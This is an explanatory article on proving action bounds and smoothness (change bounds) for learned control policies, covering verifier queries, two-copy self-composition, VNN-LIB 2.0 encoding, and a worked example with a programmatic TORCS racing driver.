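# Proving Action Bounds and Smoothness for Learned Control Policies, and Where Neural Network Verifiers Run Out of Capacity

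## What a learned control policy is and what is to be proved about it

A control policy is a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine, many times a second. Engineers long wrote such rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule by running many candidate versions, usually in a simulator, scoring how well each does the task, and adjusting the rule towards higher scores. The result is normally a neural network, a large formula whose numerical parameters nobody chose individually. A good average score is weak evidence about the worst command such a formula can produce. Formal verification uses a computer to prove mathematically that the commands obey some property for every input in a stated range. Two of the simplest properties are that the command stays within limits and that it does not change abruptly from one moment to the next.

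### A simulated racing car

TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, is a common test bed for learned drivers. Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi (2013), in *Simulated Car Racing Championship Competition Software Manual*, describe an interface that sends the driving program fresh sensor readings every 20 milliseconds of simulated time and waits 10 milliseconds for a reply. If no reply arrives, the car carries on with the last command. One such round is a time step. The readings at a time step are an observation, and the reply is an action. A very simple driver needs two of the sensors and two of the controls:

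| Name in TORCS | Role | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| speedX | sensor | unlimited in both directions | speed along the car's long axis, in km/h |
| trackPos | sensor | unlimited in both directions | 0 on the centre line, +1 at the left edge, −1 at the right edge |
| accel | action | 0 to 1 | gas pedal, from no gas to full gas |
| steering | action | −1 to 1 | full right to full left, 0.367 radians (21 degrees) each way |

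A single observation often leaves out something the driver needs. Suppose the track position is 0.5, halfway from the centre line to the left edge. The car may be drifting outwards or coming back, and each case needs different steering. The previous reading shows which case applies. If it was 0.48, the car is moving left by 0.02 per step, or 1.0 per second, and will leave the track in half a second. The sum of older readings also shows small, persistent errors, which a policy can then correct.

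For this reason, *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a function that maps a history, meaning every observation and action so far, to an action. Its driving programs for TORCS use only a fixed number of recent readings from each sensor, and "sensor history" from here on means those readings. This restriction matters for proofs because it makes the policy an ordinary function of a fixed-length list of numbers. For example, two sensors with five readings each give ten inputs.

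A recurrent network carries an internal memory from step to step instead of using the fixed window. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists such policies among the field's open problems. They are hard to verify because a verifier must account for the memory states that real histories can produce, and nobody has a good way to describe that set without also including states that never occur.

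### ReLU networks, width and depth

Most of the networks in this literature consist of layers that alternate two operations. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, writes a layer as

z = W x + b, followed by x′ = max(0, z).

Here x is the list of input numbers, W is a table of weights, and b is a list of offsets. Each entry of z is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron is one weighted sum with its ReLU. The list x′ is the input to the next layer, and the last layer outputs its weighted sums without a ReLU.

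A toy driver with three neurons shows the mechanism. Let v be the speed in hundreds of km/h and p the track position:

h₁ = max(0, p − 0.1), h₂ = max(0, −p − 0.1), h₃ = max(0, 1.5 − v)

steering = −0.8 h₁ + 0.8 h₂, acceleration = 0.5 h₃

At 100 km/h and p = 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0.4, the second 0 and the third 0.5, so the car steers gently right (−0.32) with a quarter of full gas. Within 0.1 of the centre line, both steering neurons are off and the wheel stays straight. As long as no neuron switches between off and on, the outputs are a linear formula in v and p, and the formula changes at each switch. This makes the policy piecewise linear, a property that nearly every exact method for verifying ReLU networks uses.

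Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers of neurons between input and output (some authors also count the output layer). The toy driver has width 3 and depth 1. One of Everett's demonstration networks has two inputs, a single layer of 50 neurons and two outputs, giving it 252 weights and offsets. A second layer of 50 neurons would add 2,550 more, because each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all 50 neurons in the previous layer.

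### Limits on the action and on its change

An action bound is a proved limit on the policy's output over a stated set of inputs, called the input region. For the toy driver, steering stays between −0.72 and 0.72 whenever the car is on the track, and acceleration stays between 0 and 0.75 for speeds from 0 to 300 km/h. But the sensor also returns negative speeds. When the car rolls backwards at 100 km/h, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, which is more than full gas. The acceleration bound therefore fails if the input region is extended to include that speed.

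Engineers want such a limit because a physical actuator has a range, and a command outside it has no defined meaning or does damage. Many systems clip commands before they reach the hardware. In those systems, engineers can use an action bound to determine whether any command would ever be clipped.

A change bound limits how far the action can move between two consecutive steps, which is what "smoothness" means below. The usual reasons for wanting it are mechanical. *DAMPER* (2026) notes that rapid control changes waste energy, wear out actuators and can amplify motions that the designer's model left out. According to *NFQ2.0* (2025), engineers in industry often choose the smoother of two controllers that both meet the performance criteria. Smoothness also matters for passenger comfort in vehicles, since a throttle that swings from 0 to 1 within 20 milliseconds throws the passengers about.

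Sensor noise needs a little more explanation. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the rate at which an action changes into two parts. Let s be the true state of the machine, ε the sensor error, and J the matrix of the policy's slopes, meaning how much each output moves per unit of each input. Then

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J · ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ · ‖dε/dt‖.

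The first term is the response to real motion. The second is the response to noise, and a policy with steep slopes makes it large even when the machine is standing still. Policies that read a history are especially sensitive to noise. For example, if a policy multiplies the difference between the last two readings by 20, and each reading may be off by 0.01, then the difference may be off by 0.02 and the action by 0.4, even when nothing on the road has changed.

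Papers on smooth control mostly report a smoothness score, which measures typical behaviour rather than the worst case. Ahn and colleagues measure the high-frequency content of the action signal over runs of the trained policy. On one simulated walking task, their training method reduced the score from 1.464 to 0.127. That is a large improvement in typical behaviour, but the policy could still jump violently on an input that never came up in the runs.

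### Why test drives cannot settle the question

Any finite number of test drives has the same gap. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how long random testing takes to find a rare failure. They trained five drivers in TORCS, and the median driver hit a wall once every 1,000 episodes on average. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, the median was 110,000 episodes per fall, and a 95% chance of seeing even one fall required more than 300,000 episodes, more than its entire training. In general, they write, being confident that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. A carmaker that tolerates one at-fault accident per 100 million miles would have to drive about that far to check.

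The same arithmetic applies to any rare event, including out-of-range commands as well as crashes and falls. Testing cannot establish a bound over every input, because no number of clean trials can show that the failure rate is exactly zero. Test drives also draw their inputs from ordinary driving, so the toy driver could complete any number of laps without ever encountering an input such as reversing at 100 km/h.

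Testing the policy on a grid of inputs fails too. With ten input variables and 100 values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ points, which would take about three million years to evaluate at a million per second. The gaps between grid points would remain unchecked.

Uesato and colleagues searched for failures more efficiently by training a predictor of likely failures on earlier, weaker versions of each driver. With its help, they found a crash in a median of 5 episodes. This kind of search is very good for debugging, but finding no crash does not prove that none can happen.

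### Verifiers, and proof by failing to find an exception

A verifier is a program that takes a policy, an input region and a property. It either proves that the property holds over the whole region, returns a counterexample (an input in the region for which the property fails), or gives up. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the control interface of the verifier α,β-CROWN for control engineers. The interface labels the three outcomes "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

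One family of verifiers builds on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. Researchers have applied two SMT solvers, Z3 and dReal, to neural controllers. Reluplex, from 2017, is an SMT solver made for ReLU networks.

A solver looks for one solution, while an action bound is a claim about all inputs. To get from one to the other, the user hands the solver the opposite of the property. "Every input in the region gives an acceleration of at most 1" is true exactly when no input in the region gives an acceleration above 1. For the toy driver the query reads:

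0 ≤ v ≤ 3, h₃ = max(0, 1.5 − v), a = 0.5 h₃, a > 1.

The last condition requires h₃ > 2, hence v < −0.5, which contradicts 0 ≤ v. The conditions therefore have no common solution, and the solver's verdict of "unsatisfiable" is the proof. If the region starts at v = −1 instead, the solver returns "satisfiable", and the solution v = −1, a = 1.25 is the counterexample. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) builds this reading into the standard query language for neural network verifiers, so a query is satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true together.

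Newcomers easily make the mistake of asserting the property they hope to prove instead of its negation. If a user asserts a ≤ 1, the verifier will return "satisfiable" for almost any network, which shows only that at least one input produces an action within the limit. When the action has both a lower and an upper limit, the query must allow either violation, because the negation of "0 ≤ a and a ≤ 1" is "a < 0 or a > 1".

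*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification method as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A sound but incomplete verifier typically computes limits on the network's output that are wider than the real ones. If these wider limits satisfy the property, the network does too. Otherwise the verifier can only return "unknown", because the violation may come from the extra width of the computed limits. Soundness is essential for safety work because an engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but has no such quick test for a claim that a property is proved.

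In practice, a complete verifier is one that would reach an answer given unlimited time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists termination, which means finishing after a finite number of steps, as a separate requirement, but even a verifier that terminates could take centuries.

### The policy alone and the closed loop

So far, we have treated the policy as an isolated function from sensor readings to actions. In use, each action changes what the sensors return next. If f describes the physics and π is the policy, the car's state develops as x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)). Control engineers call this combination of policy and physics the closed loop. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) states the usual closed-loop property as a requirement that, from every starting state in some set, the controller in its environment produces only trajectories that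 meet a specification. For example, the specification might require the car to keep a safe distance from the car ahead over the next minute.

Neither kind of property implies the other. A policy that always returns zero steering satisfies any reasonable action bound and has a change bound of zero, but it drives off the track at the first bend. Marzari and colleagues give a less extreme example, a policy that withstands small input errors at every step but still ends in an unsafe state because the errors add up. Conversely, the toy driver's fault in reverse is harmless if the car never reverses at that speed.

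Closed-loop proofs are much harder to get. The verifier needs a model of the physics, and any slack in its limits on the action loosens its limits on the next state, which in turn loosens its limits on the next action. Everett compares several methods on a small system, in which a controller with two layers of five neurons steers a two-variable system. Analysing the network and the physics separately produced regions over 650,000 times larger in area than the box around the states that sample runs visited. Analysing both together reduced the factor to about 1,600, and splitting the starting region into 16 pieces reduced it to 35. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, examined a more realistic task, steering a racing car by laser distance scanner. They found that the verification tools of the time could handle around 40 laser rays, while a typical scan has 1,081.

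Policy-level proofs can still be part of closed-loop proofs. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug dosing, describes a method called VerSAILLE that first uses a mathematical model of the physics to prove which actions are safe in which states. It then turns the result into a specification for the network alone. Any network that meets this specification inherits the safety guarantee, which holds for unlimited time.

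Action bounds and change bounds are realistic targets because both are properties of the policy alone. The change bound does, however, need a physical assumption about how far the readings can move in one step. A car that never exceeds 200 km/h covers at most 1.1 metres in 20 milliseconds. On a track ten metres wide, its true track position can therefore shift by no more than about 0.22 per step, and the toy driver's steering can change by no more than 0.18.

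## Stating the property over a sensor history

The toy driver reads one value from each sensor, so each of its properties fits on one line. Properties of a policy that reads a sensor history are harder to state correctly, because the policy's inputs at two consecutive steps overlap and some combinations of readings never occur in practice. A verifier checks the query exactly as written, so it won't catch a mistake in how the property was stated.

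### The input region and the order of time

Let k be the number of recent readings the policy uses from each sensor. In the driving programs of Verma and colleagues, k is 5, because the programs look up the latest two readings individually and sum the latest five.

Every reading then needs a range. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, separate limits that a system cannot violate from properties that it ought to have. They study Pensieve, a neural network that chooses one of six bit rates for each piece of a streamed video. Its 25 inputs include recent throughput measurements and download times. The player's buffer has a maximum size, so that input has a hard upper limit. The previous bit rate can take only six values, and without that constraint a solver would also search the values in between. Dethise and colleagues can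 also take a range from the lowest and highest values in a training data set. Future readings may fall outside such a range, and the proof does not apply to those readings.

The readings also need to be numbered, and papers do this in both directions. Verma and colleagues count back from the present, with −1 for the latest reading and −2 for the one before it. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, number the latest measurement first in one example and last in another. Below, r₁ is the oldest reading, and later readings have higher numbers. Reversing the order by mistake is harmless in a two-sided change bound, where it only swaps the earlier and the later step. But it turns a rising trend into a falling one and moves a condition on the latest reading to the oldest.

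### Four templates

Let x be the list of readings that the policy π receives at one step, and X the input region. An action bound over the whole region has the form

L ≤ π(x) ≤ U for every x in X.

An action bound under a condition C has the form

π(x) ≤ U for every x in X that satisfies C.

If C concerns only the inputs, it shrinks the region the solver has to search. Dethise and colleagues proved, for example, that Pensieve never gives the 1,200 kbps option the highest score when the last four throughput measurements were all 1,200 kbps, whatever the other inputs are. C can also involve another output, as in "whenever steering exceeds 0.5, acceleration is at most 0.3". The solver then looks for an input that gives steering > 0.5 and acceleration > 0.3, since inputs with steering of 0.5 or less cannot violate the property.

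A change bound compares the actions at two consecutive steps:

if |r₂ − r₁| + |r₃ − r₂| + … + |rₖ₊₁ − rₖ| ≤ δ, then |π(r₂, …, rₖ₊₁) − π(r₁, …, rₖ)| ≤ Δ.

In words, if the readings have moved little in total, the action moves little too. With several sensors, the premise usually has one such sum for each. Some papers omit the premise. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) requires a learned controller to turn a prosthetic ankle no faster than 1.5 degrees per second in one test and 2 in another, however much the sensor readings move. This requirement is stronger, and a policy that must react to sudden events may not meet it for any useful Δ.

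Monotonicity fixes the direction in which an action may respond. Suppose that π sets the sending rate of an internet connection, and that more packet loss must not raise that rate:

π(x + s) ≤ π(x) + d for every x in X and every s with 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ ε for the packet-loss readings and sᵢ = 0 for all other inputs.

The specification has to state whether the loss rises in the latest reading only or in all k of them. The number d is a tolerance for small fluctuations. The size of ε matters less when d is zero, because a large increase can be split into small ones, and if none of those raises the rate, the large increase doesn't either. When d is positive, the allowances add up, so an increase of 100ε may raise the rate by as much as 100d, which can exceed the policy's whole range.

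### Two copies of the policy and k + 1 readings

A single input can violate an action bound, but violating a change bound or a monotonicity property takes two inputs, so the query has to contain two copies of the policy. A property that relates two runs of the same program is called a two-safety property, and joining the program to a copy of itself is called self-composition. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) use these terms in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. For a neural network, self-composition means duplicating every neuron with the same weights and adding constraints that link the inputs of the two copies.

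For a change bound, the links between one input and the next come from how the history moves forward in time. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) describes this for a network that controls internet traffic, where each new input is the previous history shifted by one place, with one new entry at the end.

Earlier step: r₁, r₂, …, rₖ

Later step: r₂, …, rₖ, rₖ₊₁

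The two steps share k − 1 readings, so the query needs only k + 1 readings per sensor instead of 2k. It consists of the following conditions:

- each of r₁, …, rₖ₊₁ lies in its range
- |r₂ − r₁| + … + |rₖ₊₁ − rₖ| ≤ δ
- a = π(r₁, …, rₖ) and a′ = π(r₂, …, rₖ₊₁)
- a′ − a > Δ

The last condition covers only upward jumps. A downward jump also violates the bound, so a second query replaces that condition with a − a′ > Δ. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for both queries, the change bound holds.

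A policy with k = 2 is small enough to work out by hand. Let it steer against the car's current offset from the centre line and, much more strongly, against its drift:

π(r₁, r₂) = −0.5 r₂ − 20 (r₂ − r₁).

Writing out both steps and subtracting gives

a′ − a = 20 (r₂ − r₁) − 20.5 (r₃ − r₂).

For δ = 0.02, the largest jump is 20.5 × 0.02 = 0.41, which occurs when the whole allowance goes into the last difference. The change bound therefore holds only for Δ ≥ 0.41.

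The premise could instead limit each difference separately to 0.02. Both terms can then contribute at once, so the bound rises to 40.5 × 0.02 = 0.81. Physical limits usually take this second form, because a top speed restricts every step on its own. The racing car of the previous section can shift by up to 0.22 per step, which would give this policy a bound of 8.91, more than four times the steering range. A premise loose enough to always hold on the road may therefore give a useless bound, and tightening it excludes fast manoeuvres. An engineer who reads "the action never changes by more than 0.41" should first check which premise the bound assumes.

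Verma and colleagues state a smoothness property for acceleration: if the sum of the differences between recent engine-speed readings is below 0.006, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49. A similar property for steering has the limits 0.006 and 0.11. Their formula adds up six differences, but their explanation refers to the last six readings, which have only five differences between them. Five fits a policy with k = 5. For acceleration, the program also reads the track position and uses it to switch between two formulas. Since the premise does not restrict the track position, the proof has to cover a car that crosses the switching point from one step to the next.

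Policies that read their own previous action, as Pensieve does with the last bit rate, need one more link. As Eliyahu and colleagues point out, the later input must match the action the policy chose at the earlier step, so an output of one copy becomes an input of the other. Without this link, the proof is still valid if the solver finishes, but the solver must also search pairs of steps that cannot occur in sequence.

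The second copy is expensive. By Eliyahu and colleagues' reckoning, the worst-case effort for a network with n neurons grows from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ.

### Encoding absolute values

Most verifiers accept only linear constraints and ReLUs, so the absolute values have to go. In the premise, this takes one extra number tᵢ for each difference:

tᵢ ≥ rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ, tᵢ ≥ rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁, t₁ + … + tₖ ≤ δ.

This encoding is exact. If the constraints hold, each tᵢ is at least the corresponding absolute difference, so the true sum is at most δ. Conversely, if the true sum is at most δ, setting each tᵢ equal to its absolute difference satisfies the constraints.

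The same trick fails in the conclusion. If a user writes t ≥ a′ − a, t ≥ a − a′ and t > Δ, the solver can set t = 1,000 whatever the actions are, so it will return "satisfiable" for every policy. The conclusion therefore needs two one-sided queries.

In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) build absolute values out of ReLUs instead. Since max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q, it follows that |p| = max(p, −p) = ReLU(2p) − p. They add such formulas as small extra networks before and after the policy. This helps with verifiers that accept only a separate range for each input and a single inequality on the output. If the premise limits each difference separately, for instance, the inputs can be r₁ and the k differences, each with its own range. An extra layer adds them up to get the readings and clips these to their permitted range. The extra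 networks need no training and express the constraints exactly.

### Robustness is a stronger demand than a change bound

Zangooei and colleagues cover many two-copy properties with one formula:

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

The function f compares the two actions, and s is the perturbation, meaning the amount by which each input changes. Robustness is the case f(y, z) = |y − z| with every sᵢ between −ε and ε. For monotonicity, s is non-zero only in the chosen inputs. Then f(y, z) = z − y states that the action must not rise, and f(y, z) = y − z states that it must not fall. (The paper prints z − y for a policy whose action must not fall, which reverses the sign.)

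Earlier work on networked systems mostly proved point properties, in which x is one fixed input. For two fixed histories, Dethise and colleagues calculated how far an attacker would have to shift all of Pensieve's inputs to change the chosen bit rate. The shift was 8.1% of each input's range for an invented history with constant throughput, and 4.2% for a realistic history in which the policy had given several bit rates a high probability. Such a query needs only one copy of the network, because the original action is a known constant. But the result holds only around those two histories. Zangooei and colleagues add that reinforcement learning supplies no list of correct actions from which to choose good test points, so an expert has to think of them. Their own properties let x vary over the whole region, so the original action varies too and the query needs the second copy.

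The change bound is closely related to robustness. Subtract the earlier list of readings from the later one, entry by entry:

s = (r₂ − r₁, r₃ − r₂, …, rₖ₊₁ − rₖ).

The entries of s are the consecutive differences, so the premise of the change bound requires their absolute values to add up to at most δ. If the policy's output changes by at most Δ for every x in the region and every such s, the change bound holds. The version of Zangooei and colleagues, which limits each entry to ε, also implies the change bound whenever ε is at least δ.

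The converse can fail. In a robustness property, x and s are independent, so x may be a history that leaps about wildly. In a change bound, x already determines every entry of s except the last, and the readings in x can themselves move by no more than δ in total. Only slowly varying histories matter. Consider a policy that brakes when a reading rises suddenly:

π(r₁, r₂) = 10 · max(0, r₂ − r₁ − 0.1).

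With δ = 0.02, every history that satisfies the premise gives zero braking at both steps, so the change bound holds with Δ = 0. Robustness requires a tolerance of at least 0.2, because at x = (0, 0.2), raising the second reading by 0.02 increases the braking from 1 to 1.2.

For a linear policy, the action change is w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ, where the wᵢ are the policy's weights, so it does not depend on x. If the permitted range is at least δ wide, any s whose absolute entries add up to at most δ can arise from a real sequence of readings. The two properties therefore have the same smallest limit, δ times the largest absolute weight. In the steering example, this is again 0.02 × 20.5 = 0.41.

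The choice of property depends on the concern. Robustness is suited to sensor error, where the same moment could have produced two slightly different histories. If the concern is jerky commands in ordinary operation, the change bound is the better fit, and a robustness counterexample whose sensor history contains sudden jumps is not evidence against the policy. A completed robustness proof resolves both concerns.

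### Policies that choose from a list

Pensieve picks one of six bit rates, so its action cannot change by a small fraction. Athavale and colleagues observe that some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between two choices. A robustness property that required the same action for any two nearby inputs would rule out every useful policy. A chain of small steps connects any two inputs in the region, so, as Boetius and Leue note, all of them would have to produce the same output.

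Some tolerance is therefore necessary. Bit rates are ordered, so Zangooei and colleagues can tolerate a change of a few levels. For unordered choices, Athavale and colleagues count a pair of inputs as a violation only if the network assigns a high probability to its choice for at least one of them.

Another difficulty is that the network outputs six scores, and the policy picks the bit rate with the highest. Verifiers work well when the query specifies in advance which output has the highest score, because that condition is a short list of linear inequalities. Zangooei and colleagues therefore write a separate query for each forbidden pair of winners. For the pair (i, j), the verifier searches for an input x and a perturbation s such that output i has the highest score in the first copy of the network and output j in the second.

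In the Pensieve tests, a change of three or more levels counts as a violation. Monotonicity, the property that higher throughput must not lower the bit rate, therefore forbids six changes: from 720p to 240p, from 1080p to 240p or 360p, and from 1440p to 240p, 360p or 480p. Robustness forbids such changes in both directions, so it needs 12 queries. With m ordered actions and a forbidden change of g or more levels, there are (m − g)(m − g + 1)/2 pairs in each direction. For a policy that chooses among 30 amounts of radio capacity, with g = 16, monotonicity needs 105 queries and robustness needs 210.

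This decomposition is exact because the property fails if and only if at least one forbidden pair can occur. A proof therefore requires every query to return "unsatisfiable", and a single timeout leaves the property unproven. When two outputs tie for the highest score, these queries count both as highest, so a counterexample at a tie is genuine only if the deployed program resolves the tie to the same output as the counterexample.

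### Policies that act at random

Some policies draw their actions from a probability distribution. Aurora, a neural network that adjusts the sending rate of an internet connection, outputs the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. It raises the rate if the draw is positive and lowers it if the draw is negative. Zangooei and colleagues compare the mean outputs of the two copies, which are ordinary numbers and need no decomposition into pairs. They define a violation as a small change in the inputs that moves the mean from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. At each of these means, a draw has the same sign as the mean with a probability of at least 0.69. The policy therefore switches from raising the rate to lowering it with a probability of at least 0.48.

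A proof about the mean action does not bound the individual actions a policy draws at random. For identical inputs, the difference between two independent draws from Aurora has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Similarly, Dethise and colleagues proved that Pensieve never gives the 1,200 kbps option the highest probability under the conditions given above, but the policy still occasionally selects it when it draws at random. If operators switch the randomness off after training and always take the most probable action, as Zangooei and colleagues report they commonly do, the proof covers the actions the system takes.

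### Histories that never happen

Giving each reading its own range allows histories that no real system produces. For example, the query allows a track position between −1 and 1 to go from one edge to the other and back within 40 milliseconds. A proof that covers these extra histories is still valid, because a property that holds for a set also holds for every subset. Eliyahu and colleagues call this over-approximation and note that a counterexample may describe something that cannot occur. An engineer who finds such a counterexample adds a constraint that excludes it and runs the query again.

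Extra constraints can also remove cases in which the "violation" is sensible behaviour. Zangooei and colleagues describe a policy that should lower its data rate when the measured bandwidth falls. If all the older measurements were rising, they argue, one lower value at the end should not count against the policy. They exclude these histories by requiring that the older readings do not all rise, which in the numbering used here is

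r₁ ≥ r₂ or r₂ ≥ r₃ or … or rₖ₋₂ ≥ rₖ₋₁.

Adding constraints is riskier than leaving them out. A constraint that excludes even one possible history leaves a gap in the proof, and the solver gives no warning. Histories that contain sensor faults are easy to overlook. Verma and colleagues tested their drivers with sensors that sometimes returned a null reading. If the software turns a null reading into zero, the policy receives a history that makes no sense as a description of the car's motion. The same problem can occur at the start of a run if the software fills the missing readings with zeros. Contradictory constraints are worse, because no input satisfies them and the solver reports every property as proved. To catch this, the user can run the query once without the violation condition and check that the solver returns "satisfiable".

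When inputs depend on one another, a monotonicity proof may not cover the changes that occur in practice. Dethise and colleagues note that Pensieve's throughput, download time and previous bit rate are linked. When throughput rises, a piece of video of the same size downloads faster. The throughput property of Zangooei and colleagues raises the measured throughput but leaves every other input unchanged, including the download times. Its counterexamples may therefore be pairs that could not both occur. More seriously, a proof of the property does not cover a real increase in throughput, which also changes the download time. The general formula can address this because s may be non-zero in several inputs at once. The specification can let throughput rise and download time fall together, and a proof would then cover the real combinations along with some impossible ones.

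### Writing the query down

Until recently, the standard query language could not directly express a property of two copies of a network, because VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output. Users worked around this by merging both copies into one network file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is no longer the file that runs on the machine. Merging also prevents a solver from reusing limits computed for one copy in the other.

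Version 2.0 removes the restriction. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced it in December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in 2026. A query can now declare several networks and state that one is equal to another. The change bound for a policy with k = 2, δ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.41 looks like this, apart from the line that gives the version number:

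```
(declare-network earlier
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output A real [1]))
(declare-network later
  (equal-to earlier)
  (declare-input Z real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))

; ranges of the three readings
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= Z[1] -1.0) (<= Z[1] 1.0)))

; the shared reading
(assert (== Z[0] X[1]))

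; the differences add up to at most 0.02
(assert (<= (+ (- X[1] X[0]) (- Z[1] Z[0])) 0.02))
(assert (<= (+ (- X[1] X[0]) (- Z[0] Z[1])) 0.02))
(assert (<= (+ (- X[0] X[1]) (- Z[1] Z[0])) 0.02))
(assert (<= (+ (- X[0] X[1]) (- Z[0] Z[1])) 0.02))

; the violation: an upward jump
(assert (> (- B[0] A[0]) 0.41))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so the last line means B − A > 0.41. Positions count from zero, so X[0] and X[1] are the readings r₁ and r₂, and Z[1] is the new reading r₃. The language has no absolute value, and its only variables are the inputs, outputs and internal values of the declared networks, so a query cannot include the extra numbers tᵢ. It instead lists every combination of signs, in the four lines with 0.02. A policy with k = 5 needs 32 such lines for each sensor. To cover downward jumps, the user either runs a second query with A and B swapped in the last line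 or joins both violations with "or".

Verifiers have begun to support VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that every benchmark in the competition's main track came with a specification in the new format, and that the tools handled most of the benchmarks in it. When a tool did not support a construct, it fell back on version 1.0. That does not help with a query like the one above unless somebody has merged the two copies by hand.

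## Proving the bounds for a short program: a worked example

The change-bound query looks much the same for any policy, but the effort needed to answer it varies widely. Verma and colleagues kept this effort small by searching for short programs that could drive a TORCS car in place of a trained neural network. They then proved action bounds and change bounds for the programs they found. The programs are short enough that a reader can redo the proofs with a pocket calculator. Some of the published limits do not hold for the programs as printed.

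### A program made of PID controllers

The programs are in a small language that the authors designed for the purpose. Two operations do most of the work. The operation peek looks up a single reading in a sensor history h, so peek(h, −1) is the latest one. The operation fold combines a whole list into one value, and in the driving programs fold(+, h) is the sum of the latest five readings. (The version in the conference proceedings uses two operations called hd and tl where a later revision uses peek.)

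A language like this allows an enormous number of programs, most of which cannot drive. A template called a sketch therefore fixes the general form in advance. The sketch for TORCS permits PID controllers and conditions that switch between them.

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. A PID controller tries to hold a measured quantity at a target value ε. If r₁ to r₅ are the latest five readings, with r₅ the newest, the version used here is

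action = c₁ (ε − r₅) + c₂ [(ε − r₁) + … + (ε − r₅)] + c₃ (r₄ − r₅).

The first term, the proportional one, grows with the gap between the latest reading and the target. The integral term adds up the recent gaps, so a small error that persists still produces a growing response. The derivative term opposes changes in the reading. If the reading has just risen, r₄ − r₅ is negative and lowers the action, which keeps the controller from overshooting. The search only has to find the target and the three coefficients.

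The paper's main example controls the gas pedal. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reprint it in its revised form:

```
if (0.001 - peek(h_TrackPos, -1) > 0) and (0.001 + peek(h_TrackPos, -1) > 0)
then   3.97 * peek((0.44 - h_RPM), -1)
     + 0.01 * fold(+, (0.44 - h_RPM))
     + 48.79 * (peek(h_RPM, -2) - peek(h_RPM, -1))
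else   3.97 * peek((0.40 - h_RPM), -1)
     + 0.01 * fold(+, (0.40 - h_RPM))
     + 48.79 * (peek(h_RPM, -2) - peek(h_RPM, -1))
```

RPM is the engine speed, which is assumed to range from 0 to 1. The program reads two of the 29 available sensors. The condition on the first line holds when the track position is between −0.001 and 0.001, which on a track ten metres wide is a strip extending five millimetres to either side of the centre line. The target engine speed is 0.44 inside the strip and 0.40 everywhere else.

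If the engine speed is constant, the derivative term is zero and the other two terms add up to 4.02 (ε − r), because 3.97 + 5 × 0.01 = 4.02. At a steady engine speed of 0.30, the program therefore sets the pedal to 0.56 inside the strip and 0.40 outside it. At a steady engine speed above the target, the formula gives a negative number, which means no gas.

The derivative coefficient, 48.79, looks suspiciously large next to the others, partly because the program doesn't divide the difference between readings by the length of a time step. With steps of 20 milliseconds, it corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.98 on the rate of change per second. The per-step value still matters for the proof, because a change bound depends on differences between consecutive readings.

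### Learning the program from a network

Searching directly for the program with the best race score works badly, because a small edit to a program can change its score erratically. Verma and colleagues first train a neural network to drive, using a standard reinforcement learning method called DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). They then look for a program whose actions are close to the network's. They call the method neurally directed program search, or NDPS. It runs as follows:

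1. Drive a lap with the network and record the sensor histories.
2. Generate program templates, which have a structure but no numbers yet, and fit the numbers so that each program's actions on the recorded histories match the network's as closely as possible.
3. Race the fitted programs and keep the one with the highest reward.
4. Drive a lap with that program, compute what the network would have done in each situation the program got into, and add these cases to the record.
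5. Generate structurally similar programs, fit them to the larger record and keep the closest match. Return to step 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 4 deals with a problem that comes up whenever one driver learns by copying another. A half-finished program may steer towards a wall, which never happens in the network's own laps, so a record of those laps would give the program no guidance there. Without this step, the search found no program within its twelve-hour limit that could finish a race. Removing the sketch had the same result. With no network to imitate, the search found a slow program for the easier of two tracks (2:07.09 per lap) and none for the harder one.

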